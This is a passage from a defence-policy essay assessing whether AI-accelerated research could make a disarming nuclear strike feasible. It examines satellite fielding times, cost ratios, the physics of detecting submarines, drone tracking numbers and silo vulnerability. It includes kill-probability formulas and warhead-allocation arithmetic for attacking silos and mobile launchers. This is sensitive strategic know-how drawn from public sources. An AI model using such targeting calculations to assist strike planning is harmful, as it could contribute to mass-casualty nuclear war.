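AI could save the most time in design. It could compare thousands of antennas and orbits on a computer and write much of the satellite's software. In his longer essay, Pimpale treats programming as the best-established use of AI in research and says AI companies are already working on circuit design. He calls automated hardware design "more speculative" because current models have poor vision and often make mistakes about how physical objects behave. He attributes this to a lack of training data, since people rarely write down their everyday physical reasoning, and expects AI companies to commission the data once the skill is worth paying for.

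The parts then have to pass tests that imitate the vibration of a launch and the heat, cold and vacuum of space. AI could plan the tests, analyse the results and perhaps replace some of the tests with simulations, but it can't make a part heat up and cool down any faster. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits weapon programmes for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the laser terminals linking one set of missile-warning satellites to each other failed early tests.

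The same programme's first launch slipped by eight months, to May 2027. Officials blamed parts shortages, long waits for orders and trouble fitting components together. Circuit board assembly also ran late. The Space Development Agency (SDA), which buys satellites for the Space Force in batches called tranches, has had similar trouble. SatNews' *Space Development Agency Faces “Growing Pains” as PWSA Scaling Hits Chokepoints* (2026) reports that the move from small demonstrations to mass production exposed "chokepoints" among its suppliers. AI might find another supplier or redesign a satellite around a missing part, but a manufacturer would still have to produce the replacement.

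Launches also add delays. The missile-warning programme needs at least nine months between its two launches, which each put six satellites into different orbits.

The satellites then have to work together. SDA launched 42 data-relay satellites in September and October 2025. *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that by March, SDA had paused further launches to fix problems in those 42 and was at least three months late in showing that they could communicate by laser. AI could probably shorten some of this work, such as fixing software. *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026* (Machi, 2025) reports that a software problem delayed the third launch.

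Trials and training come last, although the Space Force has started on them early. The first prototypes of its aircraft-tracking constellation, which will not cover the whole world, are meant to supply data for improving the processing and targeting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026). Defense News' *Space Force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission* (2025) describes work on operating methods for the satellites that will track vehicles, about three years before their first launch. The Space Force has since set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, as Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* (2026) reports. AI could give crews realistic simulations to practise on, but they would still need experience with the real system to learn when it is wrong. A crew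 without it would be prone to the overconfidence that Horowitz describes.

### How long fielding takes now

GAO looked at 43 of the Pentagon's largest programmes that had already reached service. On average, they took 11 years from the start of the programme to a first usable capability. Another 17 still in development are expected to take more than 12 years.

Some satellite programmes move much faster. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, launched the first satellite of a new constellation in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* later reported nearly 200 in orbit, and *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026) reports hundreds. The aircraft-tracking constellation also has an ambitious schedule. SpaceX won a $4.16 billion contract in May 2026 to help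 field it by 2028, according to Military Times' *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space Force contract to track airborne threats* (2026), and the Space Force expects to operate second- and third-generation versions by 2035.

| System | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 43 large US weapon programmes | Start of programme to first usable capability | 11 years on average |
| SDA's third batch of missile-tracking satellites | Contract to first launch (planned) | About 3½ years |
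| SDA's 42 data-relay satellites | First launch to service (planned) | About 1½ years |
| Aircraft-tracking satellites | Main contract to working constellation (planned) | About 2 years |
| NRO spy satellites | First launch to hundreds in orbit | About 2 years |

The intervals cover different parts of the process, so the shortest ones make their programmes look faster than they were. The NRO had to design its satellites before 2024, and demonstration satellites for aircraft tracking were in orbit before SpaceX won its contract. If SDA's third batch took 3½ years to reach its first launch and another 1½ to enter service, the total would be five years, the upper end of Pimpale's estimate for preparing an entire disarming strike, which needs several such systems at once.

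A leading state might move faster. If AI made half the work on an 11-year programme ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the programme would take about six years. A new way of finding submarines could catch a slow-moving defender unprepared if the programme took three years, but that would require AI to speed up about 81% of the work.

But physical work accounts for only part of the 11 years. GAO blames much of the delay on officials locking in requirements years in advance and starting programmes before the technology is ready. A determined government could avoid some of that delay without AI. The Space Force took under 60 days to choose the company for its first aircraft-tracking prototype launch, a process that can take a year. The officer in charge credited unconventional contracts and companies that accepted shorter deadlines.

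Evidence that AI could speed up the rest is thin, as Pruet and colleagues acknowledge for science in general. Pimpale points to discoveries in mathematics and physics, and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also cites data in which AI's abilities improve at roughly the same rate across fields. However, AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories built up over decades, and no public archive exists of radar images of submerged missile submarines. If AI improves at similar rates across fields, it will also remain behind in those where it started behind. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up a project once people could not run experiments fast enough to supply it with results.

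### Whether military hardware could become ten times cheaper

Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. He says this matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1. The state with the missiles can then build more of them than its rival can afford to stop.

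To illustrate a reversed cost ratio, Pimpale imagines interceptors that cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut from $10 million, while missiles still cost $1 million. A tenfold cut would only bring the two sides to parity, at $1 million each. The numbers are hypothetical, but the starting ratio matters as much as the size of the cut. The rival's costs might also fall. If it used a borrowed or slightly older model to halve the price of its missiles, the state building $1 million interceptors would again have to outspend its rival, two to one.

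Pimpale bases his case for large savings on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research makes up 28–48% of their spending and administration 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is cost of revenues, the money spent making and delivering what they sell. These figures are correct, but they mix two years. One end of each range matches Rocket Lab's 2024 accounts and the other matches Firefly's 2025 accounts, as republished on the site edgar.tools.

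| | Rocket Lab, 2024 | Rocket Lab, 2025 | Firefly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Administration | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Cost of revenues | 51% | 48% | 31% |
| Fall in total cost if research and administration were free | 2.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Fall in cost of revenues still needed for a tenfold cut | 5.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Making research and administration free would therefore cut total costs only two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, the cost of revenues would also have to fall three- to fivefold. But AI systems cost money to run, so research and administration would not be free. If they became ten times cheaper, the cost of revenues would also have to fall tenfold.

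Research spending also covers more than salaries, though Pimpale describes it as mostly engineers' pay and analysis. In 2025, outside its cost of sales, Firefly Aerospace spent about $122 million on pay and $77 million on materials and consumables. Researchers' pay made up less than 61% of the $200 million research budget, since some of the $122 million must have gone to administrators. Without that $122 million and another $16 million for contractors and outside services, Firefly's total costs would have been about a third lower.

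A company's yearly spending is also a poor guide to the cost of one more satellite or interceptor. Rocket Lab's research budget rose by 55% in 2025, mainly because of Neutron, a rocket still in development. Cheap research would reduce the cost per weapon most when a state builds small numbers. As an invented example, suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to develop and $1 million apiece to make. If a state builds 100, each costs $101 million including development, and free research would save 99% of that. If it builds 100,000, the number of interceptors that Pimpale's attacker wants, each costs $1.1 million and free research would save only 9%.

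Pimpale reasonably replies that components are also expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and tests that show the device will work in space, and manufacturers sell too few units to spread those costs thinly. He expects larger savings on military products, because their makers also pay for extra documentation and staff with security clearances.

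The parts a company buys include the cost of their suppliers' engineering, which AI could also reduce. Whether this is enough to cut total costs tenfold depends on how many parts resemble star trackers. Suppose the physical parts of a star tracker cost $5,000 and AI removed every other cost, making it 20 times cheaper. Even if research and administration were free, about 70% of Firefly's cost of revenues, or 85% of Rocket Lab's, would also have to become 20 times cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold. Those costs also include raw materials, freight, wear on machinery, and the technicians who weld and assemble rockets. AI could make the report on a vacuum test cheaper to write, but the test would still require a vacuum chamber.

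Larger production runs may cut costs more reliably. Rocket Lab calls a higher production rate its most critical means of reducing costs. Its cost per launch fell from $7.0 million in 2023 to $4.8 million in 2025, while its launches rose from ten a year to 21. A state with large factories could achieve similar savings without leading in AI. Pimpale himself thinks China has more industrial capacity, so the United States could lead in AI and still fail to build more cheaply than China.

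### Factories and robots

Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. That is reasonable for research and administration, but a tenfold cut has to include the manual work, which Aschenbrenner's robot factories would cover.

Robots could greatly speed up production if they built more robots and factories. An industry that doubled its output every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a thousandfold in ten. If each doubling took three years, tenfold growth would take about ten. No country has such an industry yet, and the first robots would have to come from ordinary factories, with the usual shortages of parts. The doubling time would also depend on the input whose supply grew most slowly. If suppliers can make laser terminals for only 100 satellites a month, a factory with the capacity to build 1,000 can complete only 100.

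The attacker would have to keep production going, since satellites wear out. GAO reports that SDA's data-relay satellites have a life of five years. If 100,000 orbiting interceptors lasted as long, the attacker would have to replace 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day. SDA put 21 satellites on each rocket in 2025, and at that rate the replacements alone would need about 950 launches a year. Bigger rockets or lighter interceptors would reduce the number of launches, but the attacker would still have to pay for replacements every year. The attacker's rivals would also have many launches to observe.

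### Why software could arrive first

New software can skip most of these stages. A better program for analysing radar images needs no factory or rocket, and a state could apply it at once to data from every satellite that already collects suitable images. Programming is also the work that AI does best, so research would speed up most for the products that are quickest to field, including tools for cyber operations.

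The Space Force said that its first dedicated satellites for tracking vehicles would not launch until 2028, but that satellites built mainly for other missions could help sooner (Breaking Defense, 2025). Machi reports that the NRO's constellation is already supporting a new sensing and targeting mission.

Software was only 3–5% of the acquisition cost in three satellite programmes for which GAO gives figures, so free programming would hardly reduce the price of a constellation. Free programming could have a much larger military effect, because engineers cannot replace a satellite's hardware in orbit but can keep improving the software that interprets its data.

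Software cannot recover a signal that the radar never recorded, and large software projects can be as slow as hardware ones. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Faster programming alone would not have fixed the faults GAO had found in 2019: the programme was neglecting user feedback and accumulating unsolved problems.

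Slow factories and shipyards would also delay a threatened state that needed new hardware to counter its rival's new software. The first Columbia-class submarine, for example, is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

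## Whether submarines could be found and destroyed

Fast research and cheap satellites help find a submarine only if it produces a detectable signal. A submerged submarine makes noise, reflects sound and light, distorts the earth's magnetic field and stirs up the water around it. All these signals weaken with distance, and the sea is full of similar signals from other sources.

Suppose software divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into one-kilometre squares and checks each once an hour. That makes 240 million checks a day. If only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the software reports 240 submarines a day that aren't there. Making the software less sensitive removes false alarms but causes it to miss real submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) adds that tracking software can fail once false alarms are dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. Beyond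 that point, the hunter needs a sensor that collects better data.

### Sound

Passive sonar, which only listens, is the most immediate threat to a ballistic-missile submarine because it doesn't reveal the listener. Its range varies widely. Stefanick cites Chinese estimates of how far away American sensors could hear a slow submarine near the Miyako Strait, a passage between Japanese islands. The estimates are 1 to 6 km for a line of microphones towed by a ship and 5 to 63 km for a much longer line on the seabed.

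Software can extend these ranges by adding up sound over time. In the simplest case, listening 100 times as long lets the listener detect a sound ten times weaker, which roughly triples the range. But the submarine keeps moving and the sound's path through the water keeps changing, which limits how long the listener can keep adding. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the same simple case, that would change the range tenfold, more than the threefold gain from listening longer.

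Neural networks have improved some sonar tasks, especially when combined with models of ocean physics, but Stefanick reports that they still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that of the technologies in the debate, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and calls the gains evolutionary.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. The pulse weakens on the way out, and the echo weakens again on the way back. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the distance leaves the pulse a quarter as strong at the submarine and the echo one-sixteenth as strong at the receiver. The submarine can therefore hear the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and has time to leave. In the Yellow Sea, one type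 of active sonar has a range of only 3.5 to 5 km.

Better processing can separate a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed, but it can't recover an echo lost in the noise. A louder pulse also strengthens the unwanted echoes.

### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the distortion falls with the cube of distance. Stefanick gives a detection range of about 1 km and mentions claims of 6 km for new quantum sensors. The distortion is 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km, and 216,000 times weaker at 60 km. Software can subtract other magnetic variations only if a second sensor has measured them, and at long range the unmeasured variations would be much larger than the submarine's effect.

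Radar can detect some of a submarine's effects on the sea surface, though it can't penetrate seawater. Pimpale's analysis relies on satellites detecting submarine wakes with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one detailed image. Software could recognise a wake's shape among ordinary waves or compare images from several passes. However, in a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection dropped dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. A ballistic-missile submarine on patrol is usually both slow and deep. Software can't find a wake in a radar image if the wake never reached the surface or the wind erased it.

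Lasers could in principle detect even a stationary submarine. Pimpale says that certain frequencies can do so within 200 metres of the surface, which includes typical operating depths. Light weakens exponentially in water, and it has to travel down and back, so the fraction that survives is

e^(−2kd)

where d is the depth in metres and k measures how quickly the water dims the light. For blue light, k is about 0.02 per metre in the clearest ocean water. At 200 metres about one part in 3,000 survives the round trip. In moderately clear water, with k at 0.05, about one part in 500 million survives.

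The satellite also catches only a tiny share of the light that comes back. If a one-joule pulse hit a matt hull 200 metres down in the clearest water, about 50 photons would reach a telescope 500 km up with a collecting area of one square metre. This assumes that the hull reflects 5% of the light and that there are no other losses. In the moderately clear water, one photon would return for every 3,000 pulses. Scattering would reduce both numbers by spreading the beam so that much of it missed the hull. Pimpale's figure is therefore a best case for the clearest seas, and the limit would be much shallower in most oceans.

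Software can add up returns from many pulses, but the satellite moves about 7 km every second and soon passes each spot. Stefanick calculates that a laser would need about 2 kilowatts to put three pulses on a submarine as it passed over, while scanning only a single line. Scanning a strip 10 km wide, with lines 10 metres apart, would take 1,000 times the power, or 2 megawatts. Clouds would still block the light, and they cover between 50% and nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

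### Following a submarine with drones

Because satellites would spot the submarines only occasionally, Pimpale expects underwater drones to track them. A drone that follows quietly has to use passive sonar, which gives the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. Software can calculate the distance from a series of directions if the drone manoeuvres enough. If both vessels hold a steady course, many possible paths for the submarine fit the same directions, and software cannot identify the right one. The drone therefore needs to be more agile than the submarine, and faster over a long chase, without becoming noisy.

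Drones' limited endurance is another problem, though perhaps a shrinking one. A Chinese study estimated that a large drone with a new power system could travel for 12 days at 9.3 km/h, covering about 2,780 km. But *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two Chinese drones about 40 metres long with a claimed range of 18,500 km. If that claim is true, one such drone might follow a submarine for a whole 70-day patrol, in which a submarine moving at 7.5 km/h covers 12,600 km.

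Stefanick assumes that drones would have to hand off tracking of the submarine from one to another. He calculates that if they could signal over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. The new Chinese drones weaken that argument, but not his point that long-range drones with diesel engines are easy to hear. He expects a quiet nuclear-powered drone to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine, the crewed type that hunts ships and other submarines.

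### How many drones a search would take

Suppose the hunter sends N drones into a patrol area of A square kilometres. Each sweeps a strip w km wide at v km/h. If the submarines move at random, the chance of having found a particular one after t hours is

1 − e^(−Nwvt/A)

Suppose 1,000 drones search 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Each drone moves at 10 km/h and hears a submarine up to 5 km away on either side, so the width it sweeps, w, is 10 km. On average the drones take 100 hours to find a particular submarine. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 300 hours, or 12½ days.

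A disarming strike requires the attacker to know where every submarine is at the same moment, so finding each one at some point during a search isn't enough. If a submarine escapes ten hours after detection, on average, the drones are in contact with it only 9% of the time. With eight submarines on patrol, the chance that the drones are in contact with all eight at a given moment is about one in 200 million.

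The table shows how many drones would give a 90% chance of contact with every submarine at a given moment.

| Submarines and patrol area | Contact lasts 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in 10 million km² | 750,000 | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| Five in 3 million km² | 140,000 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| One in 10 million km² | 90,000 | 9,000 | 900 |

Trailing a submarine for ten times as long helps the hunter as much as building ten times as many drones, so AI that improved trailing could matter more than AI that improved detection. The calculation leaves out false alarms and interference by the defender, both of which would raise the number of drones needed. It also assumes that a lost submarine could be anywhere, which overstates the hunter's difficulty if other drones are nearby.

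An attacker that could choose when to strike would need far fewer drones. With eight submarines and contacts that last 100 hours, 3,000 drones would be in contact with all eight about 10% of the time, in periods averaging about 12 hours. But the attacker would have to know when such a period had begun.

Crewed submarines would do little better, since there are so few of them. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five Chinese or Russian ballistic-missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. He assumes that the hunters know which part of the area each target is in and that nobody interferes with them, yet they have only a 77% chance of finding all five within 180 days and about a 10% chance within 60 days.

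A hunter can skip the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. Stefanick thinks this is the most plausible method for the United States, although it would occupy much of the American attack fleet, starting in peacetime.

### Destroying them all within minutes

A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 1.7 km of its last reported position after ten minutes, and anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres after an hour. An attacker that relied on missiles would need reports only minutes old for every target.

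Underwater drones can't easily send prompt reports of a submarine's position. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and sound takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 km. A drone could send up a buoy to contact a satellite, or signal loudly through the water, but either might warn the submarine's owner.

If the drones carried torpedoes, the attacker could order them to strike without waiting for their reports. Very-low-frequency radio can carry a short order to an antenna a little below the surface. But a drone can't reply the same way, so the attacker might give the order without knowing how many drones were still tracking their targets, and would be gambling that all of them were.

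### The forecast of transparent oceans

The best-known forecast that submarines will no longer be able to hide is *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University. It puts the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80%. It envisages a dense network of sensors in space, in the air, on the surface and under water to detect chemical and biological traces as well as sound and magnetism.

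They held a two-day workshop in 2019 and divided the question into ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and counter-detection, meaning ways for submarines to avoid being found. They gave each issue two outcomes, each with a starting probability of 50%. They then judged how strongly progress on one issue would affect another, always choosing 75% or 90%, and added opinions from 16 papers and reports. Intelfuze, a program developed for intelligence analysts, combined these judgements.

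| Case | Chance that the oceans become transparent |
|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% |
| No progress in counter-detection | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

Bradbury and colleagues conclude from the small difference between 88% and 80% that counter-detection will help much less than it did in the Cold War. But that difference depends on their own judgement of how much counter-detection matters, and they don't calculate the range at which any sensor could detect a submarine.

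The study lists 26 opinions on progress in detection, and none puts the chance of sufficient progress below 65%. Seven of the 26 come from one think-tank report. One paper cited to support a 90% chance that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines is about identifying sharks from DNA in seawater. It shows that seawater holds more information than people once thought, but it is weak evidence that anyone could follow a submarine.

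The study also cites a Chinese project to use lasers on satellites to detect submarines at depths of up to 500 metres. Under the assumptions used above for 200 metres, such a satellite would receive about one photon from 500 metres for every 3,000 pulses, even in the clearest water.

"Transparent" here means that sensors could detect a large object such as a submarine. A disarming strike would also require following every submarine at once, so the forecast could come true without making such a strike possible. In a later article, Bradbury nevertheless predicted that the submarine era would probably end in the 2050s.

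Sanchez reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. After examining quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, he finds it highly unlikely that a threat to ballistic-missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That is a slightly shorter period than the Australian forecast covers, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The Guardian raises the intermediate possibility that submarines will become detectable in some waters but stay hidden in others.

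Sanchez and Stefanick both usefully examine particular sensors. But Stefanick's article went through a US Defense Department review before publication, so it presumably leaves out anything secret. A survey of known technologies also can't rule out an unknown one. This limitation matters more if automated research speeds up discovery, though false alarms and signals that weaken with distance would still be problems for a new sensor.

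### What China is building

China's Transparent Ocean programme is meant to link sensors from the seabed to space. Horowitz describes five layers: listening devices on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system that would combine the data. Chinese military writings call this AI system the "Deep Blue Brain".

In April 2025 Chinese researchers published a test of a quantum magnetic sensor carried by an aerial drone. Horowitz says that tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network of them, even in an area as small as the Taiwan Strait. By autumn 2025 China was also testing its two 40-metre underwater drones in the South China Sea.

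Reports differ on how advanced China's undersea sensor network is. In *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe exercises in August 2025 in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. They call this an early demonstration of a mature, automated system. Horowitz says the sensors and software are still in research and prototyping, and thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because underwater communication is so difficult. Horowitz's account seems more likely, since sharing tracking data during a planned exercise is much easier than finding a submarine whose commander is trying to hide.

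He is mainly worried about American attack submarines near China. A network there could hinder their operations around Taiwan without threatening American ballistic-missile submarines in the middle of the Pacific. It could also make China's own ballistic-missile submarines safer by detecting the American submarines that try to follow them.

### How the defender can interfere

Stefanick mainly argues that new undersea technology helps the defender first. China can run cables to sensors near its coast, recharge drones there and use active sonar openly. An American drone has to travel thousands of kilometres to reach the same waters and stay hidden while it is there. China can also collect years of recordings from its own sensors, which would give its AI better training data for those waters.

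Russia and China keep their ballistic-missile submarines in protected home waters, known as bastions, while American ones disperse across the open ocean. A bastion is smaller than the open ocean and so easier to search, but the hunter is also in danger there. If, in any given hour, a hunter is three times as likely to pass a hidden defensive sensor as to find the submarine, the defender has a 75% chance of detecting the hunter first. The submarine's commander can also lead a hunter over sensors whose positions he or she knows. Mines, aircraft and warships make the bastion more dangerous still, though ships and aircraft kept there can't fight elsewhere.

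Quieting has worked so well that in 2009 a British and a French ballistic-missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Further quieting may bring smaller gains once a submarine is already hard to hear above the sea around it. The evidence on China's submarines is less clear. American naval intelligence rated them fairly noisy in 2009, but in 2018 a retired American intelligence officer told Congress that the US Navy couldn't count on finding them once a crisis had begun.

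Decoys are comparatively cheap. A state can record one of its submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker, which requires no advanced AI. Russia's Surrogat drone, with an advertised range of over 1,400 km, is designed to imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Against satellites, a defender can jam the radar or send false signals back to it, although deceiving the radar convincingly requires knowing its position accurately. The defender can also cut a sensor network's cables or jam its communications.

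Many of these measures work best in a long crisis or war, which is the case Stefanick mostly considers. In a surprise attack like the one Pimpale describes, the defender might not yet have laid its mines or started jamming. A state can reduce that risk by keeping more submarines at sea and routinely checking whether they are being followed. It can do both before it knows what its rival has discovered with AI.

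### Which states are most exposed

Britain is the most exposed of the states with ballistic-missile submarines, because it relies entirely on the one it has on patrol. A hunter that followed that submarine from port would not have to search the whole ocean and would have only one target to track. In the table, tracking one submarine takes about an eighth as many drones as tracking eight in the same area. Stefanick's confidence about American, Russian and Chinese submarines may not apply to Britain's, which he doesn't assess.

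France, India and China have small submarine fleets too, but each also has nuclear weapons for aircraft or land-based missiles. China's submarines must also pass through monitored straits to reach the open Pacific.

The United States is in the strongest position at sea because its submarines are quiet and have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. It also has the most to lose from a discovery that made submarines easy to detect in the open ocean, because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does. Pakistan's and North Korea's ability to retaliate depends instead on whether their land-based weapons survive.

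## Whether land-based missiles, command links and launched warheads could be stopped

Satellites can photograph a missile silo years in advance, so an attacker only has to land a warhead close enough before the missile leaves. Two distances determine the odds. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point that contains half the shots. If the shots scatter equally in all directions, the formula in *Notes on Firing Theory* gives the chance that one shot destroys the silo as

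1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Doubling the lethal radius would do the same, but that takes a bomb eight times as powerful, because the radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Improving accuracy is therefore a much more efficient way to threaten silos than building bigger bombs.

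### What accuracy has done to silos

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whose 2006 count of Russian aim points Pimpale uses, think missile accuracy has cancelled most of the protection that concrete gives. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a summary of their longer 2017 article, puts unclassified estimates for American missiles into a targeting model. The table shows the results, except that the figures for two warheads come from a later paper, Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

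| Attack on a hardened silo | 1985 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead from a land-based missile | 54% | About 75% |
| One warhead from a submarine | Under 10% | About 80% |
| Two warheads from land-based missiles | 79% | About 96% |
| Silos left out of 200, at two warheads each | 42 | None |

Accuracy alone would not produce the result in the last row. Two warheads per silo, each with an 80% chance of destroying it, would leave 4% of the silos, or eight out of 200. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief on the same research, puts the chance at 90% for a submarine warhead, which would leave two silos.

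Lieber and Press think missiles now almost never miss and most of the remaining failures are malfunctions. If one missile in five malfunctions, a single missile has at most an 80% chance of destroying its target, however accurate it is. The attacker has to replace the missiles that fail. Lieber and Press say American crews can now retarget a missile within minutes, so a reserve missile could replace one that broke down during launch. They don't know whether American war plans use this ability.

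The attacker can also send more warheads at each silo, and accurate weapons make this more useful than planners thought for decades. They expected more than two warheads to add little because of "fratricide", in which one attacking warhead destroys another. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's blast and radiation, but six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy any warhead flying through it. The dust from a near miss could therefore protect the silo from the third and fourth warheads. Accurate weapons rarely produce near misses, and a missile that malfunctions usually never reaches the target, so it raises no dust.

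Destroying China's 320 silos for one type of missile would take a large share of an attacker's warheads. If each warhead has an independent 80% chance of destroying its target, two per silo would leave about 13 silos on average, three would leave two or three, and four would leave fewer than one. Four per silo would take 1,280 warheads, nearly three-quarters of the 1,770 that the United States deploys, and some of those silos are probably empty. The United States would then have fewer than 500 deployed warheads for China's other forces and for deterring Russia.

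Better aim also allows smaller bombs. Press says that American missiles have halved their CEP about twice since 1985, so a warhead with 1/64 of the explosive power could now do the same job. But by his own figures, the CEP fell from 183 metres to the equivalent of about 60, roughly a threefold improvement, so the warhead would need about 1/28 of the power. At that ratio, a 12-kiloton warhead could replace one of 335 kilotons. An accurate warhead can also explode in the air instead of on the ground, producing little or no fallout.

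In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that an American first strike on Russia or China would inevitably kill millions. Small airbursts might kill few people around remote silos, but a disarming strike would also have to hit airfields, storage sites and command centres, some of which are near cities.

Most of these improvements came from better navigation and fuses, with little help from AI. Automated research would therefore add less to the threat against silos than to any other part of a disarming strike. The main remaining protection for silo-based missiles is to launch them on warning of an attack, and an attacker with better AI would be more likely to use it to interfere with that warning than to improve accuracy.

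### What the critics dispute

Few critics question the numbers for silos. In letters replying to Lieber and Press, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accept that accuracy has made silos more vulnerable but say this matters little, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in them. That was a good point in 2018, but China's new silo fields have weakened it. Lieber and Press reply that many states also keep aircraft and mobile launchers in hardened shelters, store weapons in bunkers and run their forces from hardened command posts.

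The second half of their argument, about finding hidden weapons, is much more contested. They list improvements in sensors: more kinds of platform, more kinds of signal, continuous observation, sharper images and faster transmission. Carr and MacDonald object that all of these favour the searching side. The hiding side also has new technology, including electronic warfare against sensor networks and anti-satellite weapons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) suggests a better starting point by treating mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together.

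Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, make a related objection about American submarines. Lieber and Press relied partly on the US Navy's success in following Soviet submarines and expected better sensors to help again. Snyder and Pelopidas say this assumes the conclusion. They say the analysis should begin with the greatest distance at which a sensor could hear an American ballistic-missile submarine, a distance Lieber and Press never estimate.

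Lieber and Press had answered a similar complaint from the physicist Alvin Saperstein in March 2018. They said that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine at sea, and that its own new submarines will have to evade sensors that rivals develop over the next 30 to 40 years. Their reply is a fair warning against calling submarines inherently safe, but it doesn't give the missing distance. The physical limits on underwater sensors that Stefanick describes also support Snyder and Pelopidas.

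Von Hippel points to evidence that states adapt to protect their nuclear forces. In 2006 Lieber and Press wrote that Russia's leaders could no longer count on a survivable deterrent. A decade later they described a trend towards vulnerability instead. Von Hippel suggests that Lieber and Press became more cautious because Russia and China had modernised their forces and Russia was keeping more submarines at sea and more mobile launchers in the field.

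### Why a photograph of a launcher is not enough

A launcher may move between its last sighting and the weapon's arrival. That delay is the sum of the age of the latest image, the time needed to find the launcher in it, the time needed to order an attack, and the weapon's flight time.

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be almost 7 km away after ten minutes and 67 km away after 100 minutes. If it can drive in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the delay, so the area is 100 times as large after 100 minutes as after ten. In the RAND model that Geist and Lohn used, an attacker needed three large warheads to cover one launcher's possible positions after a ten-minute flight. By the same reasoning, it would need about 300 after 100 minutes. Most launchers can't drive everywhere, which reduces the number. On a single road, it would grow in proportion to the delay, to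 about 30.

Using commercial mapping software, Lieber and Press estimated that existing American radar satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes. A 90-minute-old image plus a ten-minute weapon flight gives the 100-minute delay above, so the satellites alone would not be enough. They also calculated that drones could watch the entire road network continuously, with some flying inside North Korean airspace.

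This is their most specific evidence about mobile launchers, but it covers North Korea, a small country with weak air defences. They concede in a footnote that the result doesn't apply directly to Russia or China, as Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*. China is about 80 times as large as North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. Drones would also have to survive over or near heavily defended territory in both countries. Being able to see a road also doesn't guarantee recognising a launcher on it.

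### The search in 1991 and what has changed

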